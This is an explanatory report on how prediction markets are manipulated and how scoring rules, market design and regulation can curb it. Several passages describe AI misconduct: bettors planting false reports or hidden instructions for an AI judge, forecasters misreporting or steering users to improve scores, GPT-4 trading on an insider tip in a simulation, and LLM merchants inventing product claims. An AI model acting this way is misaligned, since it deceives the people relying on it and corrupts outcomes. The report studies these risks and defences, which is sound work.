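A record can also depend on what one person writes. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at the Times of Israel, said that Polymarket bettors had threatened him over his report that an Iranian missile had struck open ground outside Jerusalem. They wanted him to attribute the explosion to debris from an intercepted missile, because an interception would not have counted as a strike under the contract's rules. He did not change the report, and he went to the police. No arrest or charge appears to have been made public. Insurance Journal mentions his account as a further sign that these contracts are vulnerable.

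The threats show that a reporter may know little about the money people have bet on a sentence. Fabian had not agreed to judge a bet, and nobody would ordinarily care about a small correction to a news story. Bettors could have offered him a bribe instead, and if he had accepted, there would probably have been no public trace of it.

In November 2025, someone altered a map that Polymarket used to settle bets on which Ukrainian towns Russia had captured. The map, published by the US think tank the Institute for the Study of War, showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad shortly before a contract on the town settled. The advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said the edit was unauthorised but did not say that a bet was the motive.

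Other people can change the event itself, sometimes for fun. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out words such as "blockchain" and "Web3". People had bet about $84,000 on whether anyone would say these words on the call, and Armstrong said he had been following the market. He easily decided the result in a few seconds, though there was no sign that he had placed a bet.

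Sport has more serious examples. In 2024 the basketball player Jontay Porter left two games early so that gamblers who had bet on him to score poorly would win. He pleaded guilty to a federal charge, and the National Basketball Association banned him for life. The gamblers used ordinary sports bets, but a prediction market contract on one player's points would create the same incentive. Porter only had to say that he felt ill, whereas losing a whole match on purpose usually takes several people.

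### Who settles a dispute

Many contracts can't be settled by a sensor or price feed, so somebody has to decide whether a deal was "agreed" or a leader was "out". On Kalshi, the company decides under the contract's written rules. Its staff can be wrong, and they had to improvise after Ali Khamenei's death, but a regulator can ask for their reasons and the company can refund customers.

Polymarket's international site sends many such questions to a separate system called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by putting up a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it within a short period, typically two hours. If someone challenges it and the dispute continues, owners of UMA's cryptocurrency tokens vote, with one vote per token. Voters in the majority earn a reward, and the rest lose a small part of their holdings.

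Voters may also have money on the outcome. In March 2025 Polymarket had a contract, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. It resolved "yes" although no agreement had been signed. One large holder reportedly cast about five million tokens, a quarter of the votes. Polymarket conceded that the result was not what users had expected but gave no refunds.

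A holder with a quarter of the votes needs about a third of the remaining votes to reach a majority. The reward for voting with the majority can attract them. A small voter who believes the right answer is "no", but expects the large holder to win with "yes", does better by voting "yes". The vote then measures what people expect other voters to do, rather than what they believe is right.

Some disputes would be hard for even an honest judge to settle. In the summer of 2025, traders exchanged more than $200 million of contracts on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. He appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit, but the token holders eventually ruled that he had not worn one. Vague wording is enough to explain a dispute like this, though losing bettors will naturally suspect corruption.

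A third way to decide how bets settle is to use a language model. Kalshi reportedly uses Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to help resolve its markets. With thousands of small contracts to settle, a model can read far more sources for each one than a person could, and it holds no contracts of its own. How much using a model changes settlement depends on whether a person checks its answer before bets are paid out.

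A model would have helped with the Paris problem only if the rules had allowed it to compare other stations and reject a reading that none of them shared. Reading the record carefully would not have been enough, because the official station reported 21.9°C and a judge who followed the contract's wording would have settled on that figure.

AI judges would also give cheats something new to attack. If the model searches the web, a bettor can publish a false report for it to find, or hide instructions to it in a web page. A bettor with private access to the same model could test thousands of versions of the false report and publish the one that works best, which isn't possible with a human judge. Having several copies of the model vote would provide limited protection, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

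Even honest traders would have a reason to study an AI model that settles bets. If they can ask the same model how it would rule on an ambiguous contract, they could bet on its answer whatever they think of the facts. The price would then forecast how the model will interpret the rules, just as the prices of Kalshi's contracts on the best AI model forecast how Arena's users will vote.

### Insiders who leave the event alone

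Some of the best-known scandals involve no tampering. In the week of the Paris inquiry, NPR listed suspiciously well-timed bets on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the announcement of an Iran ceasefire and the pardons Joe Biden granted in his last hours in office. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) found a sharp rise in bets on the war an hour before the first US strikes.

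Some of these suspicions have led to criminal cases. NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that US authorities were preparing in August to charge a serviceman thought to have made more than $1 million on Polymarket by betting on US action against Iran and Venezuela. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* describes the second arrest of an Israeli air force officer over such bets. In the earlier case, in May, an officer claimed that the whole air force was gambling.

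An insider's bet usually makes the price more accurate. If a contract on an air strike costs 10 cents and an officer who has seen the orders buys until the price reaches 40 cents, the price is closer to the truth. Economists who value prediction markets for their forecasts have sometimes welcomed such trading for this reason. But the officer has still broken a duty to keep the plan secret, and a jump in the odds an hour before an attack could warn the targets.

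Insiders can also make a market less accurate over time by driving away the people who trade with them. Suppose a contract has a 30% chance of paying, as far as the public knows, but one buyer in 20 knows that it will pay. A market maker that sells to every buyer at 30 cents loses 3.5 cents per contract on average. It has to charge 33.5 cents to break even, and ordinary traders pay the difference or stop trading.

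Whether a trader is doing research or betraying a trust depends on how they got the information. NPR describes people who stood outside the Super Bowl stadium to time the national anthem and others who searched a musician's website code for unannounced music. Anyone could have heard or read the same things. An awards juror who bet on the winner would have equally useful information but would be abusing a position of trust.

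It is often hard to tell from the bets alone which of these has happened. The organiser of the Ballon d'Or, football's best-known individual prize, filed a complaint after 12 Polymarket accounts made about $200,000 by picking the exact top five in 2026 (Halvorsen, 2026, *Ballon d'Or organizer files complaint over Polymarket bets*). Either a leak or one good forecaster with several accounts would explain those bets. Insider trading can also turn into tampering, since people who know a decision early can often change it. For example, a military officer who has bet that a strike will happen before midnight has a reason to recommend one.

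### Whether AI agents have tampered

No documented case appears to involve an AI agent that decided on its own to alter an event or a record. People are the suspects in the Paris, Israeli and sporting cases. The bitcoin pushes probably relied on software, because they required trades timed to the second at all hours. But Dai and colleagues do not establish which wallets were automated, and a person could have written a simple program to make the trades.

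Of these schemes, the bitcoin push would be the easiest for an agent to carry out, because it needs only an account on each of two exchanges. A program trained to maximise its total profit across both accounts could discover the scheme by trial and error, as the learning program did in the financial benchmark simulation.

A language-model agent could also message a reporter, publish a misleading web page or use confidential files its owner gave it for other work. GPT-4 did something close to misusing confidential files when it traded on the insider tip in its simulated job. An agent that could only place bets on Polymarket would have far fewer ways to interfere than one that also had an email account and money on other exchanges.

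## Can a forecaster be kept honest when its forecast changes the event?

A forecast can change an event because people read it, even if no one tampers with a sensor or a record. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the research, calls this performative prediction. Depositors who read that a bank will probably fail may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a warning of rising COVID-19 cases leads a government to impose restrictions that keep cases low.

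Proper scoring rules reward truthful forecasts only if the forecast can't affect the event. When it can, the event's probability depends on what the forecaster reports, so it isn't obvious which report is truthful.

### A forecast that is still correct after publication

Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes an event's probability 0.2 + 0.5p. Publishing 80% makes the probability 60%, so that forecast is too high, while publishing 20% makes it 30%, so that forecast is too low. Only a forecast of 40% is correct, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Researchers call such a forecast a fixed point. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues use it as their standard of honesty because it matches what the forecaster believes after accounting for its own influence.

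The Brier score, where lower is better, does not reward the fixed point.

| Published forecast | Event's probability afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0%, although the event then happens 20% of the time. If p is the report and q is the event's probability after publication, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures the forecast's error and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Moving the report from 40% to 0% raises the first term from 0 to 0.04 but lowers the second from 0.24 to 0.16, so the expected score improves from 0.24 to 0.20.

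Some events have several fixed points, which are forecasts that would be correct once announced. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because of how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct. Under their formula, however, the best Brier score comes from forecasting 100%, after which the run happens about 95% of the time. An AI that maximized only its score would therefore announce that a run was certain, even though a forecast of 10% would have been honest and the bank would probably have survived.

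### How large the errors can be

The Brier score shares this problem with every other strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule that makes the truth the only best report when the forecast has no influence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proves that if the event's probability drifts towards the forecast, as in the example above, the truth is the best report under these rules only if the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Otherwise the forecaster gains by exaggerating, going too low when the event is unlikely and too high when it is likely.

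The errors are smaller when the forecast has less influence. Suppose only a tenth of any change in the forecast passes through to the event's probability, and the fixed point is 10%. The best report under the Brier score is then 5%, and the event happens 9.5% of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed scoring rule can do better. If an event has only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, some rule will keep the error as small as the sponsor likes. In the first example, one such rule would lead the forecaster to report 42%, and the event would then happen 41% of the time. But that rule penalises a small error near 67% about 4,200 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. They prove that every rule with this guarantee penalises errors similarly unevenly. An AI model trained on one might learn very little about events with a probability near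 50%.

With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A forecast over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and the forecaster gains by steering the event's probabilities towards parts of the triangle where honest forecasts earn better scores. It can do this by misreporting along a curve on which all honest forecasts score the same. To penalise these misreports enough, the rule would need curves that bend very tightly, but such curves are too short to cross the triangle. Some error therefore remains, roughly proportional to the forecast's influence.

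Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random situations, each with five possible outcomes, to see how large the errors might be. The average error was 0.100, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. In a quarter of the situations, the error was above 0.138. Forecasts strongly influenced the outcome in most of these situations, so the figures don't estimate the errors in published election odds.

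### Paying a flat fee and checking the work

Chan proposes that the sponsor pay the forecaster a flat fee instead of paying for accuracy, and fine it if an audit finds that it misreported. Larger misreports are more likely to be caught. The forecaster can't increase its fee by steering the event, so it does best by avoiding the fine.

Adding fines to an ordinary scoring rule doesn't work as well. If the expected fine in the first example equals the squared gap between the forecast and 40%, the best report under the Brier score rises from 0% to 35%. Larger fines bring the best report closer to 40%, but it never reaches 40%.

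The weak point is the audit, because an auditor has to know roughly what the true probability was, and a sponsor who knew that would have little need for a forecaster. A flat fee also gives the forecaster no reason to do expensive research. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

Chan also defines honesty as reporting the probability that held before publication, which is not always the fixed point, the forecast that is still correct after publication. In his second model, confident forecasts push the event's probability back towards 50%, as when a favourite's supporters stay at home. If a candidate has a 90% chance before publication and the forecaster reports 90%, the chance falls to about 64%. The fixed point is about 78%, but Chan's audit would penalise a forecaster for reporting it.

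### Forecasting each response separately

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes asking forecasters what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. Suppose officials will impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% prevents the cases, while a lower one lets them happen, so no single forecast can be correct. But a forecaster can report that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, and this pair of conditional forecasts is correct whatever the officials decide.

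The method assumes that the forecast affects the event only through the response named in the question. If an alarming forecast also persuades people to stay home, the conditional forecasts can change the event too. A question about an election would have to cover the responses of voters, donors and journalists, which is hardly practical.

Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a new reason to lie when someone uses the forecasts to make a choice. Suppose a health agency can afford one of two vaccination campaigns. The first has a 50% chance of keeping measles cases below 10,000, and the second has a 25% chance. The agency asks a forecaster for both probabilities and picks the campaign with the higher one. An honest forecaster leads the agency to pick the first campaign and has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If the forecaster instead gives the first campaign a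 20% chance and the second an honest 25%, the agency picks the second, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The first campaign then never runs, so nobody discovers the lie.

Othman and Sandholm introduced this problem in 2010. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), they proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably lead to the best choice if a decision-maker consults one forecaster and always picks the option with the best forecast.

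### Decision markets and the need for chance

A decision market replaces the forecaster with traders. The agency opens a market on each campaign, picks the campaign with the higher price and refunds all bets in the other market. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) notes that in some of these markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse choice.

Suppose both campaigns have LMSR markets with b at 100. The first trades at 50 cents, which matches its true chance of success. The second trades at 40 cents, but its true chance is only 25%. If a trader only corrects the second price to 25 cents, the agency picks the first campaign and refunds her bets, so she earns nothing. If she also pushes the first campaign's price down to 20 cents just before the decision, the agency picks the second campaign and refunds her bets on the first, and she makes about $5 on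 average from her bets on the second. But if another trader has time to push the first campaign back up to 50 cents, the agency picks it and she loses about $22 on average.

One remedy is for the agency to choose partly at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues proposed this in 2011, together with a correction to the scores that Boeken and colleagues describe. The agency sometimes picks the campaign with the lower forecast, and divides each score by the probability it had given to the choice it made. The table shows the expected Brier score in the example with one forecaster.

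| How the agency chooses and scores | Honest forecaster | Forecaster who understates the first campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the higher forecast | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Picks the lower forecast one time in ten | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Does the same, and divides each score by the probability of its choice | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Choosing at random is not enough here, because the agency tests the false forecast too rarely. The correction gives more weight to the score when the agency makes an unlikely choice, so the forecaster's expected score is the sum of its scores on both campaigns. The forecaster can't raise that sum by changing which campaign the agency favours.

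This requires the agency to sometimes run a campaign that it believes is worse. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to choosing a sufficiently bad option at random. Making the bad choice very rare also makes a forecaster's pay depend heavily on luck. If the agency picks the campaign with the lower forecast one time in 100, the score on that occasion is multiplied by 100.

Boeken and colleagues also discuss paying the forecaster for good results. If the forecaster receives $100 when cases stay below 10,000, it wants the agency to pick the first campaign. But this payment alone gives it no reason to report honest percentages, since reporting 90% would lead to the same choice as reporting 50%. The agency can add an accuracy bonus of less than $25, which is too small to make steering it towards the second campaign worthwhile. To set the bonus, however, the agency has to know in advance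 roughly how much the campaigns differ and be able to put a value on the outcome it wants.

The other solution is to remove the event's unpredictability from the score and penalize the forecaster only for its error. In the first example, a report of 0% would then receive a penalty of 0.04 and a report of 40% would receive none. The sponsor can't observe the true probability, so it has to estimate the error from at least two outcomes under the same forecast and choice. This might work for daily traffic forecasts but not for a single election. It also removes the reward for steering without penalizing it. A forecaster who understated the first campaign would score as well as an honest one, because the agency would still never test that forecast.

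### Making forecasters compete

Hudson shows that competition between forecasters can remove the reward for steering, so no random choices are needed. The agency asks two forecasters about both campaigns and pays each according to how far its score beats the other's. It uses the more favourable forecast for each campaign. A forecaster no longer gains by making the event easier to predict, since that helps its rival just as much.

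Suppose both forecasters put the first campaign's chances at 20%, below the true 50%, and the second's at the true 25%. The agency picks the second campaign and the forecasters tie. If one switches to the honest 50% for the first campaign, the agency picks that campaign instead. The honest forecaster then wins, because its expected Brier score is 0.25 against its rival's 0.34, and lower is better. If both are honest, neither can gain by lying alone. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition works when the agency must find the best option.

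The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more, it can gain by steering the choice towards the option it knows more about. Suppose the agency averages the two forecasts, which also works in Hudson's model when both forecasters know the truth. Both know that the first campaign has a 50% chance. The second has a 25% chance, but one forecaster mistakenly gives it 45%. The better-informed forecaster reports the second honestly but gives the first only 10%. The averages are 30% for the first and 35% for the second, so the agency picks the worse campaign, and the better-informed forecaster beats its rival by 0.04. If both had reported honestly, the agency would have picked the better campaign and the forecasters would have tied.

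Competition also fails if the forecasters have something to gain outside the contest. If two AI models have the same owner, and that owner has bet on the second campaign, both models could recommend it regardless of the effect on their scores.

Hudson tested the idea on small models in an artificial setting with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way became accurate about the actions the user chose, partly by steering the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions fell, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. Models trained to compete kept improving on both measures. The competitors were versions of the same model, so the test doesn't show what happens when rivals have very different information.

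The ordinary models learned to steer because training rewarded the effect of their forecasts on the user's choice. Training on past events, as Turtel and colleagues did with news questions, offers no such reward, because a forecast can't change what has already happened. Hudson warns that a model could still learn to steer if it chooses between forecasts by their expected score, or if developers keep whichever models perform best.

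### What happens in an ordinary market

An ordinary market already has some of this competition. Suppose p in the first example is now the final price in an LMSR market that starts at 50 cents, with b at 100. A lone trader makes $2.0 on average by moving the price to the fixed point of 40 cents. She makes $5.5 on average if she instead pushes it to about 17.5 cents, which lowers the event's probability to 29%. But if a second trader then moves the price back to 40 cents, he makes $14.0 on average and she loses $11.9. He could make even more by overshooting 40 cents if he were sure of trading last.

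Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simpler market in which everyone submits a forecast at the same time. The published price is the average of these forecasts, weighted by each trader's share of the money. For the first example with the Brier score, this model gives a price of 30% with two equal traders, 38.9% with ten and 39.9% with 100. Small traders have too little influence on the event to gain much from steering it.

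One large trader can still distort the price. If she has half the money and the rest is spread among many small traders, she reports 34% and they report 38%. The market price is then 36%, but the event happens 38% of the time, as the small traders forecast. An owner who runs 100 AI agents to maximise their combined profit would count as one large trader, even if each agent's account is small.

### Do published odds change elections?

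These incentives matter in practice only if people react to published odds. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found clear reactions in experiments. They described a hypothetical Senate race to 4,151 people. When people read that a candidate was projected to get 55% of the vote, they expected her to get 56.5% on average. When they read the same forecast expressed as an 87% chance of winning, they expected her to get 64.6% of the vote.

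The researchers then had 1,171 people play an election game. Each player could pay $1 to vote for their team, and gained $2 if it won or lost $2 if it didn't. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the team's chance of winning was 20 points away from 50%, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. Projected vote shares had no detectable effect. Real voters may react less, since many vote out of duty or party loyalty.

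Field studies have found smaller effects. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* describes an experiment before the re-run of a Massachusetts legislative race that had ended in a tie. Researchers told some voters that a single vote had decided the previous election, but this barely changed turnout. In Swiss referendums, heavily publicised close polls raised turnout by a few percentage points. The author has a financial interest in the question through consulting income from a16z crypto, an investor in Kalshi.

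If the effects are this small, a forecaster has little to gain by steering a general election. Suppose raising the published odds by ten percentage points changes a candidate's real chance by half a point. The report with the best expected Brier score would then be wrong by at most 2.5 percentage points, according to Oesterheld and colleagues' formula.

Primaries may be more vulnerable, because supporters of the same party often want a candidate who can win. Lee (2026), in *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters*, reports a survey, supported by the Brennan Center for Justice, in which market odds changed voters' views of which candidates were electable, though that is not the same as changing their votes. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Breen, in *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*, that the risk of a misleading sense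 of momentum is probably greatest early in a primary. Candidates already use the odds to suggest momentum. During his campaign for governor of California, Eric Swalwell told an audience that he was ahead in "every predictive market".

Political parties have also tried to raise their own prices in prediction markets. Before Berlin's 1999 state election, the Free Democrats' local headquarters emailed members asking them to buy the party's contracts, which were trading at 4.23% in a market whose prices a newspaper published daily. According to Free Systems, the email said that many citizens mistook the market for an opinion poll.

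### How odds reach the public

A political expert interviewed by Tufts Now (2026) doubts that prediction markets sway elections, because the people who follow them are political hobbyists who already know how they will vote. But news organisations now carry the odds to a wider audience. CNN has partnered with Kalshi, and the publisher of the Wall Street Journal has partnered with Polymarket.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, compared 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 news articles. They found 44,976 price moves of at least five points that came with heavy one-sided trading. In the days after such a move, journalists quoted that market's odds about 33% more often than usual. The moves may not have caused the extra coverage, since the same news could have attracted both traders and journalists.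 A market's existing prominence was a much better predictor of whether journalists would quote it than the size of the move.

Obscure markets are cheap to move, but journalists rarely quote them. Ibrahim and Zaki divided the amount traded in a typical five-point price move by the chance of a citation within a week, and got $0.7–1.0 million for both obscure and prominent markets. A campaign or a foreign government could afford to trade this much, and a manipulator might recover much of the money. But the figure describes ordinary price moves and doesn't show that anyone could reliably buy coverage at that price.

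The odds can influence an event far more when one person controls the outcome. *How Prediction Markets Affect Political Speech* studied markets on which words Donald Trump would say in public. Words became significantly more likely to appear in his remarks in the days after such a market opened. This may be partly because people open markets on words that are already in the news. But a speaker can also follow the market and choose to say the words, as Brian Armstrong did at the end of Coinbase's call with investors.

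## Which market designs and laws reduce the incentive to cheat?

A speaker can always decide the outcome of a bet on what he will say. Market operators can't stop him, but they can limit how much he earns from it. They can also make outcomes harder to change, pay forecasters differently, or find out who is behind each account. Laws against manipulation add the threat of punishment, but they mostly depend on what a person intended, which makes them awkward to apply when a program chose the trades.

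### Limiting what a cheat can win

In an LMSR market, a trader who moves the price from p to r makes b × ln(r/p) if the event happens. The price can't go above $1, so someone who is sure she can force the event makes at most b × ln(1/p) from the market maker. If b is 100 and the price starts at 5 cents, that is about $300. Splitting the purchases among many accounts doesn't help her, because the accounts' profits add up to the same total. She can make more only if other traders push the price back down while she is buying, and the extra money comes from those traders.

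The sponsor can shrink this prize by lowering b, but that also reduces what the market pays for information. Suppose the price of 5 cents is right, and a researcher can find out for certain whether the event will happen. Five times in 100 she learns that it will and makes $300. The rest of the time she makes $5 by pushing the price down to zero. Her average profit is $19.90, so she won't do research that costs more than that.

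| Price | Average profit from learning the answer | Profit from forcing the event |
|---|---|---|
| 50¢ | $69.30 | $69.30 |
| 20¢ | $50.00 | $160.90 |
| 5¢ | $19.90 | $299.60 |
| 1¢ | $5.60 | $460.50 |

Halving b halves both columns, so a smaller subsidy discourages cheating only by discouraging research as well. The choice of question matters more. Forcing the answer is worth the same as knowing it when the price is 50 cents, but 82 times as much when the price is one cent. A sponsor gets the most information for the least temptation by subsidising questions whose outcomes are very uncertain, and should be wary of questions about unlikely disasters that one of the traders could cause.

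An order book has no such ceiling, because a cheater can profit on as many contracts as other traders will sell. Exchanges can create one with position limits, which cap how much each trader may hold. The limit has to apply to the number of contracts, not just to the money staked. The trader who bet on the Paris temperature staked only $119, well below the Iowa exchange's $500 limit, and made $21,398. A limit of 1,000 contracts would have kept the profit below $1,000.

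Position limits also restrain honest traders. If a manipulator has raised the measles contract to 38 cents, one well-informed trader may be unable to sell enough to bring it back to 30. And limits do little if one owner can open 50 accounts. US law requires exchanges to set position limits, or softer thresholds above which traders face questions, where needed to reduce the threat of manipulation. In a March notice, the CFTC (2026) asked the public how such limits should apply to prediction markets.

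### Making the result harder to change

A contract that settles on the median of three thermometers is safer than one that relies on a single thermometer. If two stations near Paris had shown 18.2°C and 18.5°C while someone heated the third to 21.9°C, the median would have been 18.5°C. The average would have been 19.5°C, and the cheat who bet against 18°C would still have won. A median fails once someone controls two of the three sources, or when the sources aren't independent. If three news sites repeat one reporter's account, they are effectively one source, and bettors could still try to change the result by threatening that reporter.

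Averaging over time works better against short bursts of trading. When Polymarket switched its bitcoin contracts to a 60-second average, the suspected manipulators' profits nearly vanished. Averaging changes the bet slightly, because "up" can lose even if bitcoin finishes above its starting price. Dai and colleagues also recommend longer contracts, but exchanges have been shortening them. By their account, contracts on asset prices have shrunk from a day to an hour, then to 15 minutes and five. Kalshi now offers 15-minute contracts on gold and silver. Dai and colleagues' evidence of manipulation comes only from bitcoin, and how well it applies to other assets will depend on how much it costs to move each price for a few seconds.

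Exchanges could also wait longer before paying out. UMA's typical challenge period of two hours is long enough to catch an obvious mistake, but perhaps not to ask a meteorologist about a strange temperature reading. At an interest rate of 5%, a week's delay costs a winner about a tenth of a cent per dollar. That seems a small price for a weather contract, though it might matter more to traders who want to bet their winnings again the same day.

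Exchanges can instead refuse to list contracts that one person can decide. CFTC staff warned exchanges about these contracts in March 2026. *Sports Contracts ‘Based On Actions Of Single Individual’ May Be Manipulation Risk* (O'Boyle, 2026) quotes their concern about sports contracts that depend on "a single individual or small group". According to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, the staff also singled out injuries, unsportsmanlike conduct and referees' decisions.

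This would rule out the bet that Jontay Porter's associates won, and a contract on which words a chief executive says. But the same principle applied outside sport would exclude some of the most useful questions, such as whether a president will impose a tariff. A contract on a large total can also be easier to manipulate than its wording suggests. One clerk might be able to add measles cases to a spreadsheet, even though no single person could infect 10,000 people, so an exchange has to check who controls the record as well as who controls the event.

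### Paying experts so that they don't want harm

Some forecasters know a great deal about an event because they can influence it. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies ways to pay such people without giving them a reason to do damage. In one example, a company's employees bet on whether a product will be released successfully, so an employee who bets against the release could profit from sabotaging it.

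Suppose the company asks one employee for the chance that the product ships on time, and pays her $100 minus $100 times her Brier score. If the chance is 40%, she earns $76 on average by reporting it honestly. If she wrecks the product and reports 0%, she earns $100.

If the company adds a $100 bonus for shipping on time, honest work earns her $116 on average and sabotage still earns $100. She has no reason to misreport, because the bonus doesn't depend on her forecast. If q is the true chance of shipping on time, her average pay is $100 × (1 + q²), so lowering q reduces her average pay. A $50 bonus would be too small, since honest work would earn $96 and sabotage $100.

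More generally, the forecaster's average pay must depend only on how well the company expects to do, and it must never fall as the company's prospects improve. This limits what the company can learn. If it doesn't care whether the product ships in May or June, it can't pay an employee for knowing which, because she could then profit by making the month more predictable, even if that made the product slightly worse.

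The protection is also expensive. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any mechanism of this kind must in the worst case pay out on the order of n times as much as an unprotected one. To see roughly why, suppose 50 employees trade in an LMSR market with b = 100, where a contract on a late release trades at 5 cents. Any employee who could cause a delay might make $300 from it, so each needs a stake in avoiding one. A bonus for shipping on time has a 95% chance of being paid, so it would have to be about $315 to offset that $300. Bonuses for all 50 would total nearly $15,800, whereas the market alone could cost the company at most $300.

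The company can save money if its employees already own shares or if it knows that only a few of them could cause a delay. It could also bar those few from trading, but it would then lose what they know. Shi and colleagues find a similar overpayment even when forecasters are limited in what they can do.

None of this is easy to apply to a public exchange. A company knows it wants its product to ship, but traders don't agree on who should win an election. An owner could train an AI agent with such a bonus in its reward, but has little incentive to, because the owner keeps the profits from tampering while strangers bear most of the harm.

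### Finding out who is behind an agent

Position limits and trading bans work only if the exchange knows which accounts are controlled by the same person. This matters more with AI agents, since one person can run hundreds of them. According to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*, Kalshi introduced mandatory employment checks in June 2026 for people trading in sensitive markets. The checks make it harder for an official to bet on his own department's decisions, although he could still tell a friend how to bet.

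The CFTC has since gone further, announcing new reporting rules for contracts whose buyers put up the whole possible loss in advance (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). From 29 January 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). This should make it easier to spot one person trading through several accounts, but it won't show whether that person or a program chose the trades.

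CME Group, which runs the largest futures exchanges in the United States, already requires each electronic order to show whether a person or an automated system entered it. A prediction market could copy this rule and also ask which language model an agent uses.

Publishing how much of a market's trading came from each model would help other traders judge how much to discount agreement between accounts. Ten accounts that agree an event is likely look like ten opinions, but ten copies of one small model proved to be worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Attackers could also use these figures to choose which model to test their false reports on. An exchange could reduce this risk by collecting the information itself and publishing only rough totals after the market closes. It would still have to take owners' word for which model they used, since orders look the same whatever produced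 them.

An exchange might go beyond disclosure and allow only approved models. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) gives a reason for caution. In its example, Alice and Bob each choose a model to bargain for them, and a regulator chooses the bargaining rules that make their shares most equal. Alice gets 0.49 and Bob gets 0.50. Alice then releases a new model that would give her an advantage under these rules, so the regulator changes them. Nobody uses the new model under the new rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

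They looked for this pattern in about 80,000 recorded games among 13 language models. In bargaining games with a regulator who wanted fairness, the pattern accounted for 25.0% of the cases in which a release moved the two sides' payoffs in opposite directions. When the regulator could also ban one model, the share rose to 40.6%, because a release could change both the rules and which model was banned. Bans reduced the problem only when the regulator could remove many models.

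The result depends on games between two parties and on a regulator who recalculates the ideal rules after every model release. No real regulator does this, and a new model might matter much less in a prediction market with hundreds of traders. Still, Shapira and colleagues show that a list of approved models could itself be manipulated, which is a reason to try disclosure first.

### Penalising lies without knowing the truth

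An exchange can't check every comment an agent posts, just as an online shop can't check every product description. Yang and colleagues found that AI merchants invented product features to win sales, and designed a penalty that relies only on customers' complaints.

Some complaints are mistaken, so even honest merchants receive a few. The platform estimates this background rate from the merchants with the fewest complaints, then ignores everything up to a threshold slightly above it. In the main test, the background rate was 5% and the threshold about 7.5%. Each merchant has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which customers see as a star rating. If D is the merchant's complaint rate and is above the threshold, the merchant loses this much reputation:

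loss = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075)

Here c sets the overall severity of the penalty. With c at 1 and a complaint rate of 12.5%, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 0.23 and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.14. The penalty is larger for trusted merchants because customers check their claims less carefully, so each complaint probably indicates more lies. The platform has to assume how quickly customers' scrutiny falls as reputation rises, since it never learns which customers were misled. Reputation recovers gradually when complaints stay low.

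Yang and colleagues tested the scheme in simulated markets built from real brands' catalogues. Each market had 30 merchants and ran for five rounds. The researchers repeated the test 30 times with each of four models. Honest merchants kept all their sales under the scheme, compared with 96% under three standard reputation systems, 91% under a flat penalty and 89% under the same scheme without its threshold. The scheme also had the best combined result for customers and honest merchants with every model.

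However, the penalty hardly changed what the merchants wrote. It protected customers mainly by sending fewer of them to merchants that lied. Merchants became more truthful only when the penalty came with the notes that prompted them to reconsider. With a version of the note that stayed in memory, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the Gemma and Llama models, which had lied most. It fell by 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had lied less. An outside trader's agent does not have to accept such notes from an exchange.

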